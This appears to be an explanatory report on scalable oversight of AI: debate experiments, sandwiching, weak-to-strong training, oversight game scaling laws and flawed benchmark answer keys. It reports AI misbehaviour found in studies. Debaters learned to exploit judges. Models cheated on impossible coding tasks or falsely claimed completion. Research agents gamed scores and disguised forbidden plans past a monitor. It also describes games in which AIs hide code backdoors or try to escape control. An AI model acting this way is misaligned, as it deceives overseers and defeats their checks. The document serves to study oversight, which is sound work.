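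Scores varied far more among the ten people who never saw an AI answer. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two scored below 60%. With only ten people, this could be luck, but seeing the model's answer first may have held back some good researchers.

Recchia and colleagues stress that one can conclude little from their results about stronger methods, such as debates with several rounds. They used models from 2023 and non-expert judges. But overseers will often know or guess what answer the model under review would give, and few debate experiments have included this condition.

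### Newer debates before human judges

Two later studies chose judges whose beliefs might bias their judgments. In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged claims about it without seeing the scientific sources. Debate worked better than a single adviser who defended an assigned answer.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific question, taking three short turns each.

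| Human judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser, assigned an answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, before a later group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% |

The first row shows the study's main result, a statistically significant improvement. But those judges happened to start well below 50%, so they could have improved just by guessing again. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 were right after the debate, and coin flips would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The third group started near 50% and improved by 11 points, though this was not significant after correction for multiple tests. With the two debate groups combined, 61.3% of the judgements were right, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Debate probably helped these people, but they were still wrong nearly 40% of the time.

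The judges had some sense of when they were right. Those who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the judges. Discussing the debate in groups did not improve accuracy. Majority votes did better, and when votes were weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The same debates helped AI judges much less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (which could be chance), and the small model Gemma-3-4b fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the stronger models already had most of the facts, so the debates added little information. Some of the weaker models may have been unable to evaluate the arguments.

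### Where the truth has an advantage

Telling the truth seems to help a debater most when the debate ends with something the judge can check. This is a single step in the 1,024-step example and a genuine quotation in the reading experiments. A dishonest debater can quote selectively, but the opponent can respond by quoting the sentence that follows.

Debate's advantage is less clear when the judge already has all the information. Carro and colleagues report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found no benefit on code and logic tasks when the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This makes sense, since a debater can't point out an error it doesn't recognise. When an error is known to exist but nobody can find it, an honest debater has no advantage under the original rules. Under the prover–estimator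 rules, the cautious side wins in such cases, even against some true claims.

A debate is closer to a contest of persuasion when the people judging it can't check the last disputed point. Carro and colleagues saw a hint of this when they had AI judges discuss their verdicts in panels of three copies of the same model. Judges who were alone in holding the correct view gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for judges who were alone in holding the wrong view. In panels of different models, lone judges gave up wrong views more often than correct ones.

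In the human experiments of 2025 and 2026, the models argued for assigned answers, and nobody had trained them to beat those judges. Training could make them more honest or better at exploiting the judges' weaknesses. Early results from debates with AI judges are mixed. Carro and colleagues describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which debate training improved accuracy on math problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton and colleagues found that models trained through debate exploited their reward less than models trained on ordinary AI feedback.

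## Supervising a stronger model, and judging research without an answer key

Researchers can measure how well a supervisor judges only on tasks where they know the right answers, and such tasks aren't beyond human ability. To study how people might supervise a stronger model, they use supervisors who are weaker than the best people available. These can be non-experts, whose work experts grade afterwards, or small AI models, whose mistakes researchers can find with an answer key. Researchers did something similar in the debate experiments by hiding a story from the judge.

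### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called *sandwiching*, which uses a model that is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. In her example, people without medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice. They may question the model, compare its answers or train it further, but they may not ask a doctor or read the medical literature. Doctors grade the result at the end. If non-experts reliably succeeded at the first attempt, on many different tasks, their method might also work where no expert could grade the result.

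Anthropic tried a simplified version in its 2022 study. Participants could chat with the model but not train it, and answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exams. The other had five minutes to answer each question about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

| Share of questions right | Exams | Stories |
|---|---|---|
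| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People chatting with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| The same, votes combined and weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants developed some sensible habits. On the exams, they asked about each option separately and restarted the conversation between questions to see whether the model contradicted itself. On the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

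The study was small, and its design somewhat favored the method. Each group had five people, and the researchers dropped the best one from each because they had scored 84% and 89% without help, more than the model. This kept the model more accurate than the unaided participants, as the design required, but it also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which people supervising a superhuman system would not. They were still overconfident. On the 84 exam questions where their combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%, only 81% of their answers were right.

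As the previous section described, Recchia and colleagues later suggested that people did well on the exams mainly by answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. Many written exams are also now too easy for newer models. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) found that GPT-5-nano, one of OpenAI's smaller models, scored about 93% on questions from the US medical licensing exam. The gap between the model and the experts is therefore small, and anyone who wants to repeat the experiment needs harder tasks.

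### Weak-to-strong training

Sandwiching is slow because it needs human participants. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI replaced the participants with a small model. They first trained the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes, a method called *weak-to-strong training*. To find out how well the large model could have done, they also trained a copy of it on the correct labels.

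They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The supervisor is the small model, the student is the large model trained on the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling is a copy of the large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, or half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

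A large student model can do better than the labels it learned from. It has already learned a lot from its earlier training on text, so the labels may only need to show it which task to do. As in RLHF, random mistakes in the labels do less harm than mistakes with a pattern, such as calling every long film review favourable.

The results varied a lot between tasks. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest student recovered about 25% of the gap when it learned from the smallest supervisor. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing, though some students recovered over 40% when their supervisors were closer to them in size. The third task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, as a reward model does in RLHF, and students usually recovered only about 10%. This result is the most worrying because its task is the closest to how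 developers train chatbots.

Burns and colleagues then changed the training to also strengthen the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. This raised the result on language questions from 25% to nearly 80%. The change helped most when the student was much larger than the supervisor, and it slightly hurt smaller students. It would presumably also reinforce the student's confident mistakes, so it suits tasks where the student is usually right.

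Too much training can undo the gain. On the preference task, when the gap between the models was large, the student often became more accurate at first, then less accurate before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about five percentage points more of the gap, but finding that moment required the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) found from theory that the student's performance depends heavily on how good the supervisor is, and likewise warned against fitting the supervisor's labels too closely.

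Burns and colleagues also pointed out two ways their experiment may be easier than supervising a superhuman model. Larger students were less likely to copy the small model's mistakes, but a model trained on vast amounts of human writing may find human mistakes much easier to copy. The large model had also read text by people who could do the tasks well. No such text exists for a task that nobody can do, and nobody could calculate the share of the gap recovered on that task, because the calculation requires correct labels.

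Other researchers have kept using this setup. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, uses the same three training runs and the same formula. By 2026, AI agents were looking for training methods that would raise the figure it gives.

### Chains of supervisors

If supervision works best across small gaps, people could supervise a slightly stronger model, use that model to supervise the next one, and so on. Burns and colleagues tried this with models of increasing size. It helped on chess puzzles, but only a little on language questions and not at all on the preference task.

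Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how often such a chain would succeed. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer, called the Guard, and an opponent, called Houdini, who tries to get past it. They used the win rates between all pairs of models to give each model one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. They then fitted lines relating these ratings to the models' Chatbot Arena ratings, which they used as a measure of general ability.

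With these lines they estimated how often oversight would succeed if Houdini's general rating were 400 points above the first Guard's:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, find a hidden killer by discussion and vote | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful behaviour hidden in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
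| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play narrated by a third model | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. The estimates assume the best number of supervisors for each game and still get worse as the gap grows.

Whether a longer chain helps depends on which player has the advantage in the game. Suppose the final model is 800 points above the first overseer, and the chain divides this gap into equal steps. Each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game, in both roles. Suppose also that there are two games, one in which the overseer plays 600 points better than an opponent of equal general ability and one in which the overseer has no such advantage.

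| Steps in the chain | Chance that all succeed, 600-point advantage | Chance that all succeed, no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 68% | 0.3% |

With two steps, each overseer faces an opponent 400 points more capable. The overseer's 600-point advantage puts it 200 points ahead, so it wins 76% of the time. Both steps have to succeed, so the chain succeeds 58% of the time. Beyond four steps the chain gets no better, because every step is another chance to fail. Without the advantage, the overseer is the weaker player at every step and will probably lose each one, so adding steps doesn't help.

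These numbers are invented, but Engels and colleagues reached the same conclusion in general. A chain can help a great deal in games that favour the overseer, while a single step is best in games that favour the opponent. Developers would therefore have to find out which kind of game they are in before relying on a chain.

The percentages for the four games are too rough to use as forecasts of real oversight. The games are simple, and the researchers told the models to be deceptive but did not train them to be. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better. Chatbot Arena ratings, which rest on people's votes, are a rough measure of ability. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but the later steps may fail together if the first overseer misses a flaw and passes it on to the next model.

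### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no single person can judge an answer, but several people each know part of the subject. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can still rule out a heart problem. Yin and colleagues found a way to measure an AI system's accuracy using only partial judgments like this.

For each multiple-choice question, the method picks one option at random and asks the specialist for that option whether it is the answer. Suppose there are four options and the specialist says no. If the AI's answer is correct, it can't be the rejected option. If the AI's answer is wrong, it is the rejected option one time in three. So if the AI has chosen the rejected option on 10% of the questions, about 30% of its answers must be wrong. In general, with K options, if the AI avoids the rejected option a fraction q of the time, its accuracy is

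(K − 1)q − (K − 2)

which here is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

A "no" carries less information than a full answer, so the method needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many verdicts to be equally precise, where A is the accuracy. That is about four times as many in the example. In one of Yin and colleagues' tests, the AI sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries and was right only about 20% of the time, so the method would need 71 times as many verdicts.

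Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' verdicts from existing answer keys instead of asking real specialists, so their experiments show that the arithmetic works but not that specialists are reliable when they rule something out. They also used these verdicts in place of correct answers to guide an automatic search for better AI systems, and the systems it found beat several designed by hand.

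The method estimates how often the AI is right overall, but it can't identify which answers are right. It also assumes that the correct answer is among the options. If a patient has a disease that isn't on the list, every specialist will rightly say no. With four options and no correct one, the AI's choice would match the rejected option a quarter of the time, and the formula would give an accuracy of 25% when the true accuracy was zero. This seriously limits the method's use in research, where nobody can list the possible answers in advance.

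### Errors that reviewers of AI research might miss

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, is about AI agents that do alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. It distinguishes *crisp tasks*, such as proving a theorem, from *fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, which people can agree on without being able to say exactly how they know. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed.

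Judging what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety is hard. Whole scientific fields have misread their evidence. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only after later experiments and Einstein's theory of 1905. Researchers who wrongly conclude that an AI system is safe may not get the chance to correct the mistake before somebody uses the system.

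Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents are not trying to sabotage the work. They give four reasons why reviewers could still miss more errors in AI research than in human research:

- Training on people's approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't make and may not look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, which tells the model under test what the test is for.
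- Agents may use arguments that people can't follow.
- Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

Agents can also produce far more papers than people can read carefully.

Ignoring even a small chance of a shared mistake can make people overconfident that a model is safe. Suppose ten papers each report a different safety test, and an unsafe model has a one-in-three chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, the model would pass all ten about once in 59,000 attempts. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and an unsafe model would pass every test in that case, its chance of passing all ten is about one in ten. A reviewer who read each paper separately might find nothing wrong with any of them.

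The usual methods of oversight may not solve this. Debate and similar methods split a hard question into easier ones, but some of these, such as how much evidence an experiment gives about a different model, still require judgement. Somebody also has to combine the answers, and existing methods don't account for errors that tend to occur together. Developers could instead train agents on similar tasks that people can grade, but they couldn't check whether the skills carried over to the tasks people can't grade.

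Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often reviewers miss such errors. They cite tests of current models on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. These tests show that models produce misleading work, but people caught it in these cases. The paper's concern is harder work, where nobody knows beforehand that success is impossible.

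Carlsmith is more hopeful. He divides research into three kinds: work that tries to improve a number, ordinary science that people can test by experiment or check by proof, and conceptual research that people can judge only by thinking about it. A lot of alignment research looks to him like ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. If AI agents could do that part safely, they could run many experiments on oversight to help people evaluate the conceptual part. Bowkis and colleagues would reply that even after a clean experiment, people still have to work out what the result implies about a future model. Both could be right, since a result that is easy to check may still be hard to interpret.

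### Ten failures with a score

Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested AI agents as researchers on very different kinds of work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose problems that existing tests can measure. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them out and sharing their scores.

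For each problem, the agents tried to raise the scores on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). The researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score each method closed, much as Burns and colleagues measured the gap recovered. They combined the results using a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the distance on one benchmark and none on another scored zero. They also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

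The agents made progress on all ten problems. The best method for each also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and it still worked on larger models. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over in this way.

The comparison with people is less clear. The researchers chose seven of the problems and paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for one of them. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people had one attempt and no chance to see results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest.

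A monitor caught 39 cases of agents cheating among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents had copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. The real share could be higher, because the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8 and may have missed tricks that another model or a person would have noticed.

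The benchmark scores, the check on other abilities and the hours of work were measurable, though AI judges produced some of the scores. People had to decide which ten problems mattered and which benchmarks represented them. People must also judge whether better scores mean that a model will behave better in use. Chen and colleagues call their tests proxies, and did not check whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks.

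In an early trial on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 was asked to improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet. After about 60 hours, the unfinished version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet had been working to raise the score on this audit, so the gap between the two versions may be larger in ordinary use.

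### Two questions without one

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. No benchmark could settle these questions. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the researchers who wrote those papers then judged the results. The team chose this method because ordinary peer review is overstretched and often depends on luck.

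The agents, which ran on the same Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. But they made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both studies. It is easy to check whether code runs and an experiment finishes, but the authors had to judge whether the work answered the question.

Like the mathematicians who set the First Proof challenge, those authors had already worked on the question themselves, which made them unusually good judges. They may also have preferred their own approach to an equally good alternative. Two papers are too few to show how often agents would fail at such work.

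The rejections don't contradict Chen and colleagues' results, because an agent with a score to improve can try hundreds of methods and keep the best, while an agent with an open question has to decide for itself what would count as an answer. The rejections also don't settle the worry about errors that reviewers miss. The danger Bowkis and colleagues describe comes from work that looks good, and these judges saw that the work was poor. An ordinary reviewer, who hasn't spent months on the same question, might be easier to convince.

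They suggest an experiment that would measure this directly. One team would have an agent hide errors in research papers, and a second team would look for them using AI. As with OpenAI's planted bugs, the researchers could then count how many errors the second team missed. The count would be most useful if the hidden errors resembled those that agents make by accident, but judging whether they do is another fuzzy task.

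## Benchmarks whose answer keys were wrong

Most of the experiments described so far scored judges or models against an answer key. People write these keys and make more mistakes as the questions get harder. When a key is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer loses the point, and its score makes it look weaker than it is.

### How FrontierMath's errors came to light

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred unpublished maths problems, run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is at research level. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). Every answer is a whole number or another exact mathematical object, so a short program can check a submitted answer against the key. The answers are complicated enough that a guess has less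 than a 1% chance of being right.

Other experts reviewed each FrontierMath problem for mistakes and ambiguities. Epoch AI then ordered second reviews of a random subsample, which found errors in about one problem in 20. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gave the original estimate of the error rate as 7%.

Both figures were far too low. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them thoroughly. A month later, Epoch released a second version. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

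Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". The blogger abvx, in *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, mentions lost minus signs, off-by-one answers, and correct solutions copied wrongly into the checking program. abvx also says GPT-5.5 reportedly helped find many of the errors, but gives no source.

The second reviewers probably missed so much because a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Like a referee checking a proof, a reviewer is likely to follow the author's solution instead of solving the problem from scratch, and can make the same mistake. AI models couldn't help find errors in 2024, when the best solved less than 2% of the problems, but by 2026 they could solve many. If several models keep reaching the same answer and the key has a different one, that is a reason to check the key. These errors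 therefore tend to surface only once models can solve the problems, by which time the benchmark is about to become too easy.

A few errors had surfaced before the full review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 the grading program for one problem turned out to have rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. Another problem, which was public, had an error in its text, and several models had correctly solved it as written rather than as its author intended.

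An AI-assisted review can miss an error in an answer key if the models make the same error. It could also bias the corrected keys towards the answers models tend to give, so it was important that humans checked each flag.

### How much the correction changed

After the correction, scores rose for every model, but the rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led in June with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score rose from about 35% to 72.5% and attributes most of the rise to the corrected keys.

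Some of the rise probably came from a new run or different settings, as well as from the corrections. Two Tier 4 problems are public and don't count towards the score, so GPT-5.5 had solved 17 out of 48. Removing seven faulty problems raises this only to 17 out of 41, or 41%. Epoch corrected 12 others, which could add at most 12 correct answers, for a total of 29 out of 41, or 71%. GPT-5.5 would have had to solve all 12 to reach 71%, though it had solved only a little over half of the problems that needed no correction.

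The errors also made Tiers 1 to 3 look harder than they were. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once by October 2025. Epoch AI estimated that more attempts by the same models would raise this to 70% at most. The later revision left only 172 of the 300 problems unchanged, also 57%. If models could never score on a faulty problem, they had already solved nearly every sound one.

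That is probably too strong. Fable 5, a much newer model, still missed 13% of the corrected problems, and a model can get a badly worded problem right by guessing what the author meant. But many problems that seemed too hard for the models in 2025 may have seemed so only because their answer keys or wording were faulty.

### Why wrong keys matter most near the top

Suppose 10% of a benchmark's keys are wrong. A solver who never makes a mistake will lose the point on each of those questions and score 90%. More generally, if a share e of the keys is wrong and a model's true accuracy is a, the model scores about

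a × (1 − e)

as long as it almost never matches a wrong key by accident.

A model that scores 95% on this benchmark must have matched the key on at least half of the faulty questions. Luck could explain some of these matches on a multiple-choice test, but hardly on a test like FrontierMath. Otherwise, the model must have made the same mistakes as whoever wrote the key, or seen the key, perhaps in its training data.

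Benchmark owners can test for the second possibility by keeping some answers secret. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and had access to most of the solutions, but Epoch planned to withhold the solutions to 50 randomly chosen problems. A model that did much worse on those problems than on the rest would arouse suspicion.

Wrong keys distort scores most for the best models:

| True accuracy | Score with 10% wrong keys | True error rate | Apparent error rate |
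|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| 80% | 72% | 20% | 28% |
| 98% | 88.2% | 2% | 11.8% |
| 99.8% | 89.8% | 0.2% | 10.2% |

The test overstates the weakest model's error rate by a tenth and the best model's about fiftyfold. The last two models differ tenfold in how often they fail, which would matter a great deal to anyone relying on them, but their scores differ by only about five questions out of 300, so a reader of the scores would conclude that progress had almost stopped.

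### Audits of coding tests

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, consists of 500 tasks from real Python projects. A model has to change a project's code to pass a set of tests. People reviewed all 500 tasks before publication, partly to screen out unfair ones.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it was abandoning the benchmark. Useful Machines reports that OpenAI had audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected working programs.

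This percentage doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, because models are much more likely to fail a task whose test rejects working programs. But 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks is 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the slow progress may have been due more to the benchmark than to the models. The audit would also have missed most tests that were too lenient, since models pass those.

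OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. By July OpenAI had withdrawn that recommendation as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, AI agents ran the tests, read the files and flagged suspicious tasks, and five software engineers then independently reviewed each flagged task. The engineers found more faults than the agents. The difference was largest for tests that check too little, which the engineers identified in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

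If 30% of the tasks are broken, the highest honest score would seem to be about 70%, a limit that Hyrax (2026) attributes to OpenAI. Pass rates had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so some of those points were probably unearned. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

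Copying may not explain the whole excess, because a good program can still pass a test that checks too little. If the 9.4% of tasks with such tests had no other fault, the limit would be about 79%. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole benchmark that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable, which puts the limit between 76% and 85%. Some tests required the model to use the original programmers' class names, which it wasn't given.

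### Questions chosen because models fail them

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions from many subjects. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published papers contradict about 29% of its answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. Researchers at Alibaba produced *HLE-Verified* (2026), a checked and repaired version, in response to reports of ambiguous questions, incorrect answers, and explanations that don't match the answers.

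How the organisers chose questions probably made this worse. They accepted a question only if leading models of the time had failed it, which is a sensible way to make a test hard. But a model that answers correctly is also counted as failing if the answer key is wrong.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the benchmark keeps only the questions that models fail. If models answer 80% of all the questions correctly, they fail 190 of the 950 sound questions and are marked wrong on practically all of the 50 faulty ones. Filtering raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to 21%. If the models had answered 95% correctly, only about 48 sound questions would remain, and about half of the final test would have wrong keys. The questions that models fail therefore need more careful checking as models improve.

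### Tasks that nobody has timed

We learn little from a coding benchmark, even one with perfect tests, if nobody knows how hard its tasks are. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people need to complete it. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it has a 50% success rate. METR estimates this by fitting a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, then finding where the curve crosses 50%.

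This works only if there are enough tasks on both sides of the crossing. METR has few tasks that take people 16 hours or more, and in May 2026 it warned that horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Mythos Preview's estimate was "at least" 16 hours. A model with a horizon of 30 hours and one with a horizon of 300 would both pass most of METR's tasks, so their results would barely differ.

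METR also has few measured human times for its longest tasks, because they are expensive to collect. Having three people each complete 20 tasks that take 80 hours each would mean paying for 4,800 hours of skilled work, or nearly three full-time years. The alternative is to estimate how long people would take.

Such estimates can be very rough. Epoch and METR developed MirrorCode, in which a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. The hardest task that models could definitely do when Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* came out was a program of about 16,000 lines that converts formatted text into web pages. In that piece, MirrorCode's main developer, Tom Adamczewski, says he thinks an engineer without AI would need several weeks, but he calls this guess "extremely speculative". If engineers would need only half as long, a time horizon based on his guess would be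 twice as long as it should be.

Cheating adds another uncertainty. METR got three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts where the model cheated. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks. It solves eight honestly, fails six, and passes the tests on the other six by cheating.

| How the evaluator scores cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As failure | 8 of 20, or 40% |
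| As success | 14 of 20, or 70% |
| By leaving those attempts out | 8 of 14, or 57% |

The model's time horizon is shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for a user who needs the work done, but the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Leaving out the attempts in which it cheated assumes that the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks, but it probably cheats more on the ones it can't do.

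### Tests without an answer key

A benchmark doesn't need an answer key if an answer can be checked without knowing it beforehand. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, and the Comparator tool checks the result.

The formal statements here can be wrong, even though there are no expert answers that could be. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already written 50 of the statements. Epoch had an AI model write the other 18 and is looking for experts to review them, since its own staff are not Lean specialists.

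Each of five models got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets, Astra solved three more, but each solution cost between $363 and $1,384, so the $300 limit would have excluded all three. A model also gets no credit for a correct proof that it can't write out in Lean within the budget. Writing a proof in Lean can add a lot of work, since the Erdős disproof that took 1.2 million lines of Lean is 18 pages long in ordinary mathematics.

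Another Epoch benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, avoids that burden by choosing questions whose solutions an ordinary program can check. Such questions are hard to find. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports that the benchmark has 15.

The mathematicians who contribute the problems also write the checking programs, which can contain mistakes, as FrontierMath's did. If a program accepts a wrong solution, other mathematicians will probably notice, because news that a model has solved an open problem attracts attention. If it rejects a correct solution, the model may just appear to have failed again.

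Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests using contests in which people already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same rules as the students' solutions. This can also work for law articles or short stories, but the score again depends on how well people judge. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that mathematicians spent two days at Harvard grading AI proofs. They passed proofs whose flaws were minor and easy to repair, but some proofs were so close to the pass mark that the final scores were partly a matter of chance.

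### Combining many tests

Even a benchmark without errors has a limited range. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that bad and extremely bad models both score 0%, while good and extremely good models both score 100%. The Erdős benchmark, for instance, can't yet separate the four models that scored zero. Because of this limit, Ho and colleagues propose combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

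The method gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predicts that the model's score will be

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where s describes how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores.

This makes it possible to compare models that have no useful test in common. Suppose s is 1 for two benchmarks. An old model scores 50% on the easy one and about 1% on the hard one, and a new model scores about 99% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. A third model scores 90% on the easy benchmark and 10% on the hard one, so it is 2.2 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2.2 points below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 4.4 points harder than the easy one, and the new model is 4.4 points above the old one.

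Wrong keys can distort this scale too, because the formula assumes that a good enough model can reach 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 98% belongs 3.9 points above the benchmark's difficulty. If 10% of the keys are wrong, it scores 88.2%, and the formula puts it only 2.0 points above. The other benchmarks used in the scale can partly correct for this, but less so if most of them also have wrong keys.

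A single score also doesn't show what each model is good at. In September 2026, Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 on the general index. Astra set a record of 170 on a separate index for mathematics, but scored 164 on the one for software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

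## Whether people notice when models improve

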